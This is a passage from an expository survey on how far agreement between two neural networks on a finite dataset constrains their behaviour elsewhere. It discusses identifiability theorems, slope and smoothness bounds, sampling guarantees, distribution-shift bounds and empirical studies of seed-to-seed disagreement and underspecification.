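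Sontag (2001), in *For differential equations with r parameters, 2r+1 experiments are enough for identification*, proves a general result of this kind. The motivation came from cell biology, where researchers try to work out unknown reaction rates from a limited set of experiments. One example is a model of an enzyme and its messenger RNA with five unknown parameters, for which 11 measurements at random times are enough. The theorem says that for a model with r parameters, 2r + 1 random inputs will distinguish every pair of parameter settings that any input could distinguish. It has four conditions:

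1. The output is a real-analytic function of the parameters and the input together, which means that near every point a convergent power series describes it.
2. The inputs vary continuously over a connected space.
3. The measurements are exact.
4. The inputs are random, in the sense that the theorem allows for exceptional lists of inputs that together have zero volume.

The number 2r + 1 comes from counting dimensions, which is simplest when each input is a single number. If two parameter settings give different functions, the difference between the functions is analytic and not zero everywhere, so its zeros are isolated points. A list of inputs fails to separate the two settings only if every input on the list is one of those zeros. Specifying the pair of settings takes 2r numbers, and choosing inputs from isolated points adds no further dimensions. The set of lists that fail for some pair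 therefore has at most 2r dimensions, so it has zero volume in the (2r + 1)-dimensional space of all lists.

By the same count, fewer inputs are enough for easier tasks. If one of the two parameter settings is fixed, only r parameters are free, and Sontag notes that r + 1 random inputs are enough. If both functions are fixed before the inputs are drawn, a single random input separates them with probability 1. The larger numbers matter because training uses the data to choose the parameters, so the networks are not fixed in advance.

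Some classes need fewer than 2r + 1 inputs. A cubic has four parameters, so the theorem gives a bound of nine inputs, but four are enough. But Sontag constructs, for every r, an analytic model for which no set of 2r inputs is enough, so the general bound cannot be lowered.

### Networks that the theorem covers

Some networks replace ReLU with tanh, an analytic function that rises smoothly from −1 to 1. Grohs and Trödler (2026), in *Full Rank and Stable Sampling of Tanh Networks*, show that almost every list of 2P + 1 inputs determines the function of every tanh network of a given design with P parameters. If two such networks agree exactly on those inputs, they agree on every input. The inputs can all come from one small region, because an analytic function that is zero throughout a region is zero everywhere.

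Two tanh networks of the same design are a counterexample to the second premise, because zero distance on enough random inputs does determine their behaviour on other inputs. Grohs and Trödler add that the argument also works for other analytic activation functions.

The conditions still exclude many practical comparisons. A tanh network with a million parameters needs 2,000,001 inputs, and a dataset may have far fewer. The pixels of a digital image usually take one of 256 brightness levels, so for a given image size and list length, there are only finitely many possible lists of images. Together these lists have zero volume, so all of them could be exceptional. The inputs to a language model are sequences of tokens, which do not vary continuously.

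### ReLU networks with unrestricted weights

ReLU networks fail the first condition because ReLU is zero for every negative number and positive for every positive one, which no analytic function can be. This lets the bump b be exactly zero over long stretches and nonzero between them.

Sontag gives a one-parameter counterexample to show that the theorem needs analytic functions. A ReLU version of it is ReLU(x − t), where the unit switches on at x = t. With t = 3 and t = 4, the outputs are both zero at x = −1, 0, 1 and 2, but at x = 5 they are 2 and 1. For any finite set of inputs, any two values of t above the largest input give identical outputs on the set. Sontag's own version uses a function with derivatives of every order, so smoothness alone is not enough for the theorem to hold. A second example, with parameters on a circle, shows that restricting the parameters to a bounded set is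 not enough either.

Grohs and Trödler cite an earlier proof that no finite set of inputs separates all ReLU networks with one hidden layer, even after excluding networks with redundant units. This is because any finite set of numbers leaves gaps, and the bump can be made narrow enough to fit into any of them.

With unrestricted weights, the bump can also be as high as we like. Multiplying b by a million, for example, adds 300,000 at x = 1.5. Agreement on the dataset therefore places no limit on the difference at 1.5. *Optimal approximation of smooth functions by ReLU neural networks* (2026) expresses the same problem through sup-norm entropy, a measure of how many functions it takes to approximate every function in a class to a given accuracy on all inputs. For ReLU networks without a limit on the weights, this quantity is infinite, even if the outputs are clipped to a fixed range. Such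 networks can produce a separate bump of height 1 on each of the intervals from 1/2 to 1, from 1/4 to 1/2, from 1/8 to 1/4, and so on. The worst-case distance between any two of these infinitely many bumps is 1, so no finite list of functions contains a close approximation to each.

Limiting the weights reduces the height of a bump but does not remove it. *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable* (Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender, 2022) calculates how many inputs it takes to reconstruct every ReLU network of a given design to a chosen accuracy on all inputs. The proof uses bumps that are zero outside a small cube. If a cube contains no data point, a network that computes a bump inside it gives the same outputs on the data as a network that always outputs zero.

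An empty cube is easy to find when a network has many inputs. Dividing each side of a 15-dimensional cube into three equal parts gives 3¹⁵, or about 14.3 million, smaller cubes, so a million data points leave more than 13 million of them empty. For networks with 15 inputs, seven layers of up to 45 units and weights no larger than 2, Berner and colleagues find that reconstructing the network's function to within 1/1024 would take more data points than atoms in the universe. This bound holds even if each input is chosen based on the network's earlier outputs.

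The requirement is strict because the reconstruction must succeed for every network in the class, even the hardest one. This leaves open whether a typical network is as hard to reconstruct.

### Exact and approximate agreement

Sontag's theorem assumes exact measurements, and the paper makes no claim about noise. Real comparisons are always approximate, if only because computers round numbers. Even for polynomials, small differences at the measured points can allow much larger differences elsewhere. Two cubics that agree exactly at −1, 0, 1 and 2 are equal everywhere. If they instead differ by up to 0.01 at each of those points, they can differ by up to 0.016 at x = 1.5 and up to 11.2 at x = 10.

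Analytic networks can be much worse. Take the tanh network

g(x) = 15·tanh(100(x − 1.4)) − 15·tanh(100(x − 1.6)).

At x = 1.5, the output of g is almost exactly 30. At the inputs −1, 0, 1 and 2, the two terms nearly cancel, and the output is below 10⁻³³. Because g is analytic, it can't be exactly zero throughout an interval, but a computer using standard double precision rounds both tanh values to the same number at those inputs and returns zero. The network has seven parameters, so 15 random inputs would determine its function if the outputs were exact. If all 15 were between −1 and 1, an ordinary computer would return zero for every one.

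Grohs and Trödler prove a guarantee for approximate agreement too. It covers tanh networks whose parameters lie in a closed and bounded set that excludes certain degenerate cases, such as a hidden unit with no effect on the output or two units that duplicate each other. For almost every list of 2P + 1 inputs there is then a positive number δ such that, over a bounded region of inputs,

largest difference anywhere in the region ≤ (largest difference on the list) / δ.

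They warn that 1/δ can be large. For example, the network 2g has the same hidden units as g and twice the outgoing weights. The two networks differ by 30 at x = 1.5, but by less than 10⁻³³ everywhere between −1 and 1. If the list comes from that interval and the set of parameters includes both networks, δ is below 2·10⁻³⁵. A guarantee with such a small δ is valid but has no practical use. Stricter limits on the weights would exclude g and allow a larger δ, but the theorem does not give its value.

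The objection about finitely many points is therefore right when the functions are analytic and their outputs are exact. It gives much less assurance for networks compared on a computer, because two functions can agree to every available digit on the data and still be far apart elsewhere.

### Limits on slope

What prevents a bump between data points is a limit on how fast the output can change. A function is Lipschitz with constant K if moving the input by some distance changes the output by at most K times that distance. Suppose two networks both have this property and differ by at most η on the dataset. Then for any input x,

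difference at x ≤ η + 2K·(distance from x to the nearest data point).

Each network's output can change by at most K times the distance from the data point, so two networks that agree there can differ by at most twice that amount, which happens when their outputs change in opposite directions. With K = 1 and exact agreement at −1, 0, 1 and 2, the networks differ by at most 1 at x = 1.5. This rules out the bump of height 30. Its slopes are 100 and −100, so if two networks differ only by this bump, at least one of them must have a slope of 50 or more in magnitude somewhere.

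Unlike identification from finitely many points, the bound covers ReLU networks, and a small disagreement on the data adds only its own size to the bound instead of growing by an unknown factor. But the bound weakens with distance from the data. At x = 10, eight units from the nearest data point, it allows the networks to differ by as much as 16.

The inequality also requires a value for K. An upper bound on K can be computed from the weights, but it grows quickly with depth. For a network with L layers, Berner and colleagues' bound is c^L, where c is the maximum size of any layer's weight matrix under a common matrix norm. With 20 layers and c = 2, that is about a million. If the outputs are probabilities between 0 and 1, the inequality is then informative only for inputs within a distance of about 0.0000005 from a data point. The true maximum slope may be far smaller, but using a smaller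 K would require a proof.

Even with a moderate K, covering the input space takes an enormous number of data points. Berner and colleagues show that sampling on a fine enough grid reconstructs every network with limited weights. However, in their bound, halving the permitted error multiplies the number of points by 2^d, where d is the number of input values. That is a factor of 2 for one input value and 1,024 for ten.

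### Limits on higher derivatives

A limit on slope also helps relate the average difference over a region to the largest difference in it. Suppose inputs are spread evenly over a ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, and the difference between two networks has slope at most 1. A spike of height 0.1 with this slope is about 0.1 wide in every direction, so it fills roughly 0.1¹⁰ of the cube and adds about 0.1² · 0.1¹⁰ = 10⁻¹² to the average squared difference. Two networks can therefore have an L2 function distance of one millionth over the entire cube, not just over a sample, and still differ by about 0.1 somewhere.

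Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality in Uniform Convergence of Deep Neural Networks*, use a general inequality of this kind. If the difference has bounded derivatives up to order α, then

largest difference ≤ constant · (L2 function distance)^(2α/(2α + d)).

With d = 10 and α = 1, the exponent is 1/6, which turns 10⁻⁶ into 0.1, as in the spike example. With α = 10, the exponent is 2/3, and 10⁻⁶ becomes 10⁻⁴. In both cases the constant depends on the size of the derivatives. The improvement from a higher α does not apply to ReLU networks, because their slope jumps at the boundaries between linear regions.

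Ding and colleagues prove that this affects learning. They consider ReLU networks with limited weights and slopes that learn a smooth function of d input values from n noisy examples with evenly spread inputs. For suitable network sizes, the average error can shrink at the best possible rate while the largest error, for the hardest such function, shrinks no faster than n^(−1/(d+1)). With nine input values, making the largest error ten times smaller would take at least about ten billion times as many examples. They prove better rates for networks with smooth activation functions such as GELU and SiLU, which many recent language models use.

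Smoothness helps only if the derivatives are also limited in size. The tanh network g has derivatives of every order, but its slope reaches 1,500 near x = 1.4, so it can rise to 30 after one data point and return almost to zero before the next.

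## What agreement on a sample implies about inputs outside it

A limit on slope restricts how much two networks can differ near the data, but a usable limit is rarely available. Random sampling gives a guarantee without requiring any knowledge of the networks' internals. That guarantee applies only to the distribution that supplied the sample, and it covers most inputs from that distribution rather than all of them.

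### No disagreements in n trials

Suppose someone finishes training two classifiers, then draws n new inputs independently from an input distribution and finds that the classifiers agree on every one. Let p be their true disagreement rate under that distribution. Each input produces agreement with probability 1 − p, so n agreements in a row have probability

(1 − p)ⁿ.

When p is large, such a run would be a remarkable piece of luck. We can rule out every p for which its probability is below 5 per cent. The borderline value satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the borderline is

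p ≈ 3/n.

At 95 per cent confidence, the true disagreement rate is therefore at most about 3/n. With n = 10,000 that is 0.03 per cent, which still allows 300,000 disagreements in a billion inputs. Lowering the limit to one in a billion would take three billion inputs without a single disagreement. Raising the confidence to 99 per cent changes the limit to about 4.6/n, so the same limit would take only about 1.5 times as many inputs.

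The 95 per cent confidence applies to the test rather than to any particular pair of networks. A pair with a disagreement rate above 3/n has less than a 5 per cent chance of passing, but someone who tests 1,000 such pairs may see up to about 50 of them pass. The inputs must also be independent. Ten thousand consecutive frames of one video provide far less evidence than 10,000 independent inputs.

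A similar rule holds for numerical outputs. At 95 per cent confidence, the two networks differ by more than their largest difference in the sample on at most about 3/n of all inputs. The sample does not limit how much larger those differences can be.

### Averages and rare differences

Benjamin and colleagues needed only a few hundred inputs to estimate the L2 function distance to within a few per cent because they were estimating an average. The requirement of three billion inputs applies to finding rare differences. If two classifiers disagree on 10 per cent of inputs, a sample of 900 typically gives an estimate within about one percentage point, a tenth of the true rate. Estimating a rate of one in a million with the same relative precision takes about 100 million inputs. A sample of 900 has less than one chance in a thousand of containing even one such disagreement.

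Rare differences can also make the estimate of an average inaccurate. Suppose two networks agree except on one input in a million, where their outputs differ by 1,000. The average squared difference is 1, so the L2 function distance is also 1, but a sample of a few hundred inputs will almost always give an estimate of 0. Small samples worked for Benjamin and colleagues presumably because their networks differed a little on many inputs. A small sample can't confirm this, because it tends to miss rare large differences.

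### Why the training set does not count

The 3/n rule, like the law of large numbers, applies only to networks fixed before the sample is drawn. It therefore doesn't apply to a network's training set, which was used to choose the network. Two classifiers that fit every training label agree on the whole training set whatever their true disagreement rate, so their agreement there is not evidence that the rate is low.

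It is possible to allow for this kind of selection. Suppose an engineer compares 1,000 compressed copies of a network with the original on 10,000 inputs, and keeps a copy that never disagrees. A copy with disagreement rate p passes with probability at most e^(−pn), so the probability that any of the copies with a rate of p or more passes is at most 1,000·e^(−pn). Setting this to 5 per cent gives p = (ln 1,000 + 3)/n, or about 0.1 per cent instead of 0.03. For M pairs of networks, the limit is

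(ln M + 3)/n.

This is a simple case of uniform convergence, a guarantee that sample averages are close to the true averages for every network in a class at once. Because the guarantee holds for every pair of networks, it holds for whichever pair training produces.

The limit on the disagreement rate depends on the size of the class the networks come from. Two networks with a million parameters each, stored in 16 bits, have 2^32,000,000 possible pairs, a number whose natural logarithm is about 22 million. With 10,000 inputs, the limit is above 2,200, which is uninformative because no rate can exceed 1. The limit drops below 1 only after about 22 million inputs and reaches 1 per cent after about 2.2 billion. If the networks can be of any size, no number of inputs is enough, because one network can match the other on any finite sample and differ almost everywhere else.

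There are sharper methods than counting every possible network. *Quantifying and Improving Transferability in Domain Generalization* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2021) uses Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of functions can match random labels on the sample. This helps little if the networks can match almost any labels. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) takes a pessimistic view of the whole approach for deep networks. If new inputs can still be drawn after training, testing on them is much easier, because the networks are then fixed and the 3/n rule applies again.

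### When the inputs change

Even a fresh sample is informative only about its own distribution, and networks in use often meet a different one. How much a distribution shift can raise the disagreement rate depends on which inputs become more common. Let P(x) be the old probability of input x and Q(x) the new one, and suppose that no input becomes more than B times as likely, so that Q(x) ≤ B·P(x). Summing over the inputs on which two networks disagree gives

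new disagreement rate = Σ Q(x) ≤ B·Σ P(x) = B·(old disagreement rate).

With B = 10, a limit of 0.03 per cent becomes 0.3 per cent. The average squared difference also grows by at most a factor of B, so the L2 function distance grows by at most a factor of √B. The disagreement rate between the two toy classifiers, which classify by shape and by colour, grows by the full factor of B. When blue balls and red cubes increase from 1 to 50 per cent of the pictures, B is 50 and the disagreement rate rises from 1 to 50 per cent.

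For text, B can be very large because small changes in the probability of each word multiply. If every word can become 1.1 times as likely given the words before it, a passage of 100 words can become 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800, times as likely. Multiplying a limit of 0.03 per cent by 13,800 gives a limit above 100 per cent, which rules nothing out.

If some of the new inputs had no weight before, no finite B exists, and agreement on the old inputs implies nothing about the new ones. The house-number reader with a planted backdoor is an example.

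### Comparing distributions through pairs of classifiers

The total variation between two input distributions gives one bound on how much two networks' disagreement rate can rise when inputs come from the second distribution instead of the first. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities of any set of inputs under the two distributions. The inputs on which the networks disagree form one such set, so their disagreement rate can rise by at most that amount.

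This is often far too pessimistic, because total variation includes changes that make no difference to the classifiers. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, inputs lie between −1 and 1, and the correct label switches at 0. Under the old distribution 10 per cent of inputs are below 0, and under the new one 90 per cent are, so the total variation is 0.8. But a classifier that switches at 0.01 is wrong only between 0 and 0.01, so its error is 0.9 per cent on the old inputs and 0.1 per cent on the new ones.

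In 2010, Shai Ben-David and colleagues published a divergence that considers only the sets on which two classifiers from a given class H can disagree. With d for the disagreement rate, it is

the largest value of |d_new(h, h′) − d_old(h, h′)| over all pairs h, h′ in H.

This number is called the HΔH-divergence, though some papers double it. The name refers to the inputs to which exactly one of the two classifiers gives a particular label. By definition, the disagreement rate of any two classifiers in H rises by at most the divergence between the old inputs and the new ones. If the divergence is small, classifiers that mostly agree on the old inputs also mostly agree on the new ones.

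In the class of rules that switch label once, at some point between 0 and 1, two rules disagree on the interval between their switching points. Suppose the old inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the new ones fill only every other strip of width 0.001, twice as densely. The total variation is 0.5, but the probability of an interval never changes by more than 0.001, so the divergence is 0.001.

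Neural networks lose most of this advantage because two flexible networks can disagree on almost any set of inputs. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, add that searching over all pairs is often intractable and that the resulting bounds are usually too loose to be useful. Some of the bounds' pessimism is warranted, though. When Zhang and colleagues moved the parameters of a trained digit classifier away from their best values, its accuracy on the original kind of image could stay high while accuracy on a shifted kind dropped significantly.

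### Training a critic to disagree

Someone who intends to use one particular classifier f doesn't need a guarantee for every pair. Rosenfeld and Garg therefore keep f fixed and search for a single opponent g, which they call the critic. The disagreement discrepancy between them is

Δ(f, g) = d_new(f, g) − d_old(f, g).

If y is the function that gives the correct labels, a classifier's disagreement rate with y is its error rate, so

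error on new inputs = error on old inputs + Δ(f, y).

Δ(f, y) cannot be calculated without labels for the new inputs, so the method assumes that some simple critic has a discrepancy with f that is at least as large. The critics are linear functions of f's internal features or of its logits, and they are trained to agree with f on old inputs and disagree with it on new ones. Suppose f has an error rate of 5 per cent on old inputs, and the critic disagrees with it on 2 per cent of old inputs and 20 per cent of new ones. The bound on f's new error rate is then 5 + (20 − 2) = 23 per cent, plus an allowance for sampling. With 10,000 inputs of each kind and 99 per cent confidence, the allowance is 3.4 percentage points.

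The critic nearly matches f on the old inputs but differs from it on a fifth of the new ones. If even a linear function of f's own features can do this, then agreeing with f on the old inputs does little to restrict what a network does with the new ones.

Rosenfeld and Garg tested the bound on 11 image datasets with many kinds of shift. For networks with ordinary training, it held in every case when the critics used features and in 98.9 per cent of cases when they used logits. Four earlier methods, which aim for an accurate estimate instead of a safe limit, avoided underestimating the error in only 12 to 30 per cent of cases. The bound was safer but less precise, off by an average of 28 points with features and 15 with logits, compared with 7 to 11 for the earlier methods.

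The assumption is least plausible for networks whose training is designed to give old and new inputs similar internal representations. This makes it hard for a critic to separate the two kinds of input, even where their correct labels differ. With such networks, the logit version of the bound held in only 75 per cent of cases. Rosenfeld and Garg had expected this weakness.

The search for a critic can also miss the largest discrepancy. Labels change in jumps, so gradient-based training has to replace the disagreement rate with a smooth substitute. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* that a critic can be optimal for the existing substitutes without reaching the largest true discrepancy, so the bound may be too low. They designed a substitute without this flaw, at least when the critic can be any function, and used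 it to find a larger discrepancy in almost 80 per cent of the scenarios they tested.

### Disagreement between runs as an estimate of error

Unlabelled inputs from the new distribution are enough to measure how often two networks disagree there, and that rate can also indicate how often they are wrong. Two networks that each have error rate ε can disagree on any share of the inputs from zero to 2ε. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, found that two training runs usually disagree at a rate close to ε. They trained 100 copies of an image classifier on 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, varying only the starting parameters. The average test error was 33.7 per cent and the average disagreement rate was 30.7 per cent. When the copies differed in their training photographs instead, the figures were 34.1 and 35.4 per cent.

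Their explanation is calibration, which means that stated probabilities match actual frequencies. Treat the share of runs that choose a label as the probability of that label. With two labels, collect all the inputs for which a share q of runs choose the first label. Two random runs disagree on such an input with probability

q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q).

If the runs are calibrated, the first label is correct for a share q of these inputs, and a random run errs on those with probability 1 − q. The second label is correct for the rest, and a random run errs on those with probability q. The overall error rate is therefore 2q(1 − q), which is also the rate at which two independent runs disagree. For q = 0.9, both rates are 18 per cent.

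Without calibration, the disagreement rate and the error rate can differ widely. Suppose that for each image in a group, 90 per cent of runs answer "cat", but only 60 per cent of the images show cats. The disagreement rate is still 18 per cent, but the error rate is 0.6·0.1 + 0.4·0.9 = 42 per cent. In the extreme case, all runs give the same wrong answer on every image, so the disagreement rate is zero and the error rate is 100 per cent.

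Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, point out that using disagreement between networks to estimate test error is circular in practice. The estimate relies on calibration, and checking calibration on new data requires the labels that the method was meant to replace. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this. The problem is serious under distribution shift, where calibration is least dependable. With 25 networks trained on CIFAR-10, Kirsch and Gal found that calibration worsened as disagreement grew, and was markedly worse on a related dataset with images from another source. Test error still rose almost linearly with disagreement, so the pattern is partly unexplained.

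The pattern does not hold under every shift. Jiang and colleagues trained networks on photographs, paintings, cartoons or sketches and tested them on the other kinds of picture. For networks pretrained on a large collection of photographs, disagreement was close to test error in most combinations. The exceptions were networks trained on photographs and tested on cartoons or sketches, and networks trained on sketches and tested on photographs.

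### Agreement on the line

A second regularity links agreement on old inputs with agreement on new ones. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, compared hundreds of image classifiers on more than 20 pairs of old and new datasets. Earlier work had found that for many pairs of datasets, the classifiers' accuracies on the old and new data lie close to a straight line once each percentage is converted to the point on a standard bell curve with that percentage of the area to its left (50 per cent becomes 0 and 95 per cent becomes 1.645). Baek and colleagues found that whenever accuracies follow a line, the agreement rates of pairs of networks do too, and that the two lines nearly coincide.

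One of the new datasets, CIFAR-10.1, consists of photographs collected to resemble the original CIFAR-10. Its agreement line has a slope of 0.857 and an intercept of −0.205. For two networks that agree on 95 per cent of the old photographs, the line gives 0.857·1.645 − 0.205 = 1.205, which converts back to 88.6 per cent agreement on the new ones. The same line gives an estimated accuracy of 88.6 per cent on the new photographs for a network with 95 per cent accuracy on the old ones. The accuracy line, which requires labels to fit, gives 87.9 per cent.

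| New images | R², accuracies | R², agreement rates | Average error of accuracy estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 (photographs) | 0.999 | 0.997 | 1.11 points |
| CIFAR-10.2 (photographs) | 0.999 | 0.996 | 3.93 points |
| fMoW (satellite images) | 0.998 | 0.995 | 1.30 points |
| Camelyon17 (tissue samples) | 0.263 | 0.226 | 5.47 points |
| iWildCam (wildlife cameras) | 0.738 | 0.424 | 4.95 points |

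The method fails on the tissue and wildlife images, where neither accuracies nor agreement rates follow a line. This failure can be detected without labels by plotting the agreement rates. Detecting the milder problem with CIFAR-10.2 requires labels. Both sets of points there lie almost perfectly on a line, but the lines have different slopes, 0.839 for agreement and 0.768 for accuracy.

Drawing the line takes several networks, though saved copies from a single training run worked nearly as well as networks from separate runs. It also takes unlabelled inputs from the new distribution, so the line can't predict behaviour on inputs nobody has collected. The match between the slopes for agreement and accuracy seems to be specific to neural networks, since the two slopes differed in other kinds of model.

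The line also doesn't help with pairs that agree on the entire sample. 100 per cent agreement corresponds to a point infinitely far out on the bell curve, so any line with a positive slope predicts perfect agreement on the new inputs too. A network and a copy of it with a bump added between the data points would contradict that prediction.

### When independently trained networks must agree

These regularities describe what networks tend to do. Eaton, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Model Agreement via Anchoring*, prove conditions under which two separately trained networks have to agree on average. They start from an identity about the network m whose output is always the average of f's and g's. If R is the expected squared error, then

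d₂(f, g)² = 2·(R(f) + R(g) − 2·R(m)).

For any two errors a and b on the same input, (a − b)² = 2a² + 2b² − 4·((a + b)/2)². The squared distance between two networks is therefore four times the amount by which averaging their outputs lowers the risk (expected squared error) below the mean of their two risks. If f and g both have a risk of 0.22 and their average has a risk of 0.21, the squared distance is 4·(0.22 − 0.21) = 0.04, and the distance is 0.2.

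Two ReLU networks with n hidden units each can run side by side as one network with 2n hidden units that outputs their average. The average therefore can't beat the best network of twice the size. Let Rₙ be the lowest risk that any ReLU network with n hidden units can reach. If f and g both come within ε of it, then

d₂(f, g)² ≤ 4·(Rₙ − R₂ₙ + ε).

Suppose the lowest achievable risk is 0.250 with 1,000 hidden units and 0.249 with 2,000, and two networks with 1,000 hidden units each have a risk within 0.001 of the best for that size. The squared distance between them is then at most 0.008, so the distance is at most 0.09. The networks must be close even though neither is accurate, and however far apart their parameters are. Low loss alone could not establish this, because adding each network's distance from the labels shows only that, at a risk of 0.25, the networks are at most 1 apart. The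 earlier argument about noisy labels also gave a limit tighter than 1, but it required the lowest loss achievable by any function, whereas this argument uses the lowest loss achievable by a network of twice the size.

Some network size always meets the condition on Rₙ − R₂ₙ. If the targets and the risk lie between 0 and 1, doubling the network can reduce the best risk by more than 0.01 at most 100 times. This guarantees only that a suitable size exists somewhere below 2¹⁰⁰ hidden units, a bound too large to be useful. Eaton and colleagues expect the best risk to level off much sooner, because in practice error tends to fall as a power of network size, with smaller gains from each doubling. They suggest that this may help explain why larger models agree more from one training run to the next.

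The condition on ε is harder to check because it concerns the best of all networks with n hidden units, connected in any way, and no training method guarantees a result close to that. If a network twice the size does little better, that is some evidence that the condition holds, but the larger network may have trained badly. For two networks that already exist, measuring their distance on fresh inputs is easier and more reliable. The theorem is more useful for predicting whether a future training run will give a similar function.

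Its guarantee is also an average over the distribution that defines the risk, so a squared distance of 0.008 allows the outputs to differ by 1 on 0.8 per cent of inputs. The guarantee does not cover inputs that have no weight in the distribution.

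## Image classifiers and small networks that fit the same data

A network with a bump between the data points is easy to build by hand, but training may never produce one. Some researchers have tested whether training can reach unusual functions by steering it towards them. Others have repeated ordinary training with different seeds and compared the resulting networks.

### Starting from random labels

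In an early attempt to steer training, *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them* (Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas, 2019) used random labels. The researchers made several copies of every training photograph, then blanked out some pixels in each copy and gave it a random label. They trained a network to fit these labels, then used its parameters as the starting point for training on the original photographs with the correct labels. SGD is stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, which corrects the parameters after each small batch of examples.

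ResNet18, an 18-layer image classifier, reached 100 per cent training accuracy on CIFAR-10 from both a random start and a random-label start. Its accuracy on test photographs was 84.8 per cent from the random start and 56.0 per cent from the random-label start. Two networks with these accuracies give the same label to every training photograph but must disagree on at least 28.8 per cent of the test photographs.

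The parameters moved little in the second stage. The distance they moved, divided by the size of the final parameters, was 0.21 from the random-label start, compared with 0.95 from a random start. Training seems to have changed the bad network just enough to fit the correct labels.

These results are for plain SGD. Most people add momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, and regularisation, which penalises large weights. They also use augmentation, which here means random crops and flips of the training images. Liu and colleagues tried these additions separately and together, with five seeds each.

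| Added to plain SGD | Test accuracy, random start | Test accuracy, random-label start |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 84.8% | 56.0% |
| Regularisation | 87.4% | 83.2% |
| Augmentation | 93.4% | 89.4% |
| Momentum | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| Augmentation and regularisation | 94.7% | 94.2% |
| All three | 95.3% | 95.3% |

Augmentation and regularisation together reduce the gap from 28.8 points to 0.5. Augmentation obviously helps by adding inputs that the network has to get right. Liu and colleagues conclude that regularisation matters more than previously thought, because it steers training away from bad functions long before the network fits the data. But momentum alone also removes nearly all of the gap, and it doesn't penalise any function. At the setting they used, momentum makes steps up to ten times longer when successive corrections point the same way, so longer steps may be part of the explanation.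 They acknowledge that very large steps could let plain SGD escape a bad starting point.

The experiment proves that training can reach very different functions that fit the same data, but not that this happens by chance. From random starts, the test accuracy of plain SGD varied by only about 0.2 points between seeds.

More recent work also suggests that regularisation makes networks more alike. Mason-Williams and colleagues trained several network designs on CIFAR and TinyImageNet photographs with ten matched seeds, so that each regularised network had the same starting parameters and data order as an unregularised one. Regularised networks often disagreed less with each other on test images than unregularised ones did, although this varied with the design and the dataset.

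### Memorising the same random labels

Networks trained from ordinary random starts can also learn different functions if the labels contain no pattern. In *Memorization in image classification*, Attri and Guth (2026) trained 20 small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with the correct labels and another 20 with random labels. The networks in the second group shared the same random labels and differed only in their starting parameters.

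With correct labels, disagreement stayed low on both training and test images. With random labels, the networks' predictions became almost identical on the training images but moved further apart on the test images, even as each network grew more confident. Across different starting parameters, a network was equally likely to give a test image any of the ten labels, so two independent networks would disagree on about 90 per cent of test images.

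The networks are almost no distance apart on the dataset but disagree elsewhere as much as random guesses would, which is very close to the mathematical worst case. This also rules out the idea that networks that memorise their training data all give a new image the label of the most similar training image, using the same measure of similarity, because they would then agree on new images too.

Only the labels differed between the two groups, so the agreement among ordinary classifiers can't come from the training method alone. It also depends on there being a pattern to learn. Attri and Guth used one small network design and one set of photographs, and left open whether the same happens when a large model memorises isolated facts.

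### Underspecification

Correct labels may still leave part of the pattern undetermined. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training pipeline (including the network design, training data and training procedure) underspecified if it can return many networks that do about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. This is stricter than fitting the same training set, because the networks must also perform similarly on data they were not trained on.

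One example is an epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the average number of days D a person is infectious. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, so early data determine only this difference. Suppose the rate is 0.2 per day. Both β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2 give this rate, but about 30 per cent of the population is infected at the peak with the first pair and about 4.5 per cent with the second. The starting guess for D determines which forecast the fitting procedure returns.

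D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a flaw that every training run shares. As an example of a shared flaw, they cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks helped predict the diagnosis in the training data, so the most accurate network on similar data had to use them, whatever the seed. With underspecification, a network without the flaw can score just as well on such data, and whether training produces one depends on chance.

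Retraining with a new seed won't remove a weakness that all runs share, but different data might. If the failure varies between seeds, some runs may already be good enough, but you can't identify them from the ordinary test score, and you can infer little about one run from testing another.

### Fifty classifiers and ten retina models

To look for underspecification in image classifiers, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, changing only the seed. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network already trained on 300 million images. They tested all the copies on ordinary ImageNet photographs, on heavily distorted versions, and on ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of everyday objects in varied positions and settings. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

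| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

Between copies of ResNet-50 trained from different seeds, accuracy varied about twenty times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. If each copy made its mistakes independently from image to image, the standard deviation on 50,000 images would be at most about 0.2 points, so chance errors can't explain the observed 2.4 points. Accuracy on ordinary images also didn't predict which copies would be most accurate on distorted ones.

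Most of the loss in accuracy was nevertheless common to all the copies. Pixelation lowered the average accuracy of ResNet-50 by 56 points, far more than the variation between seeds.

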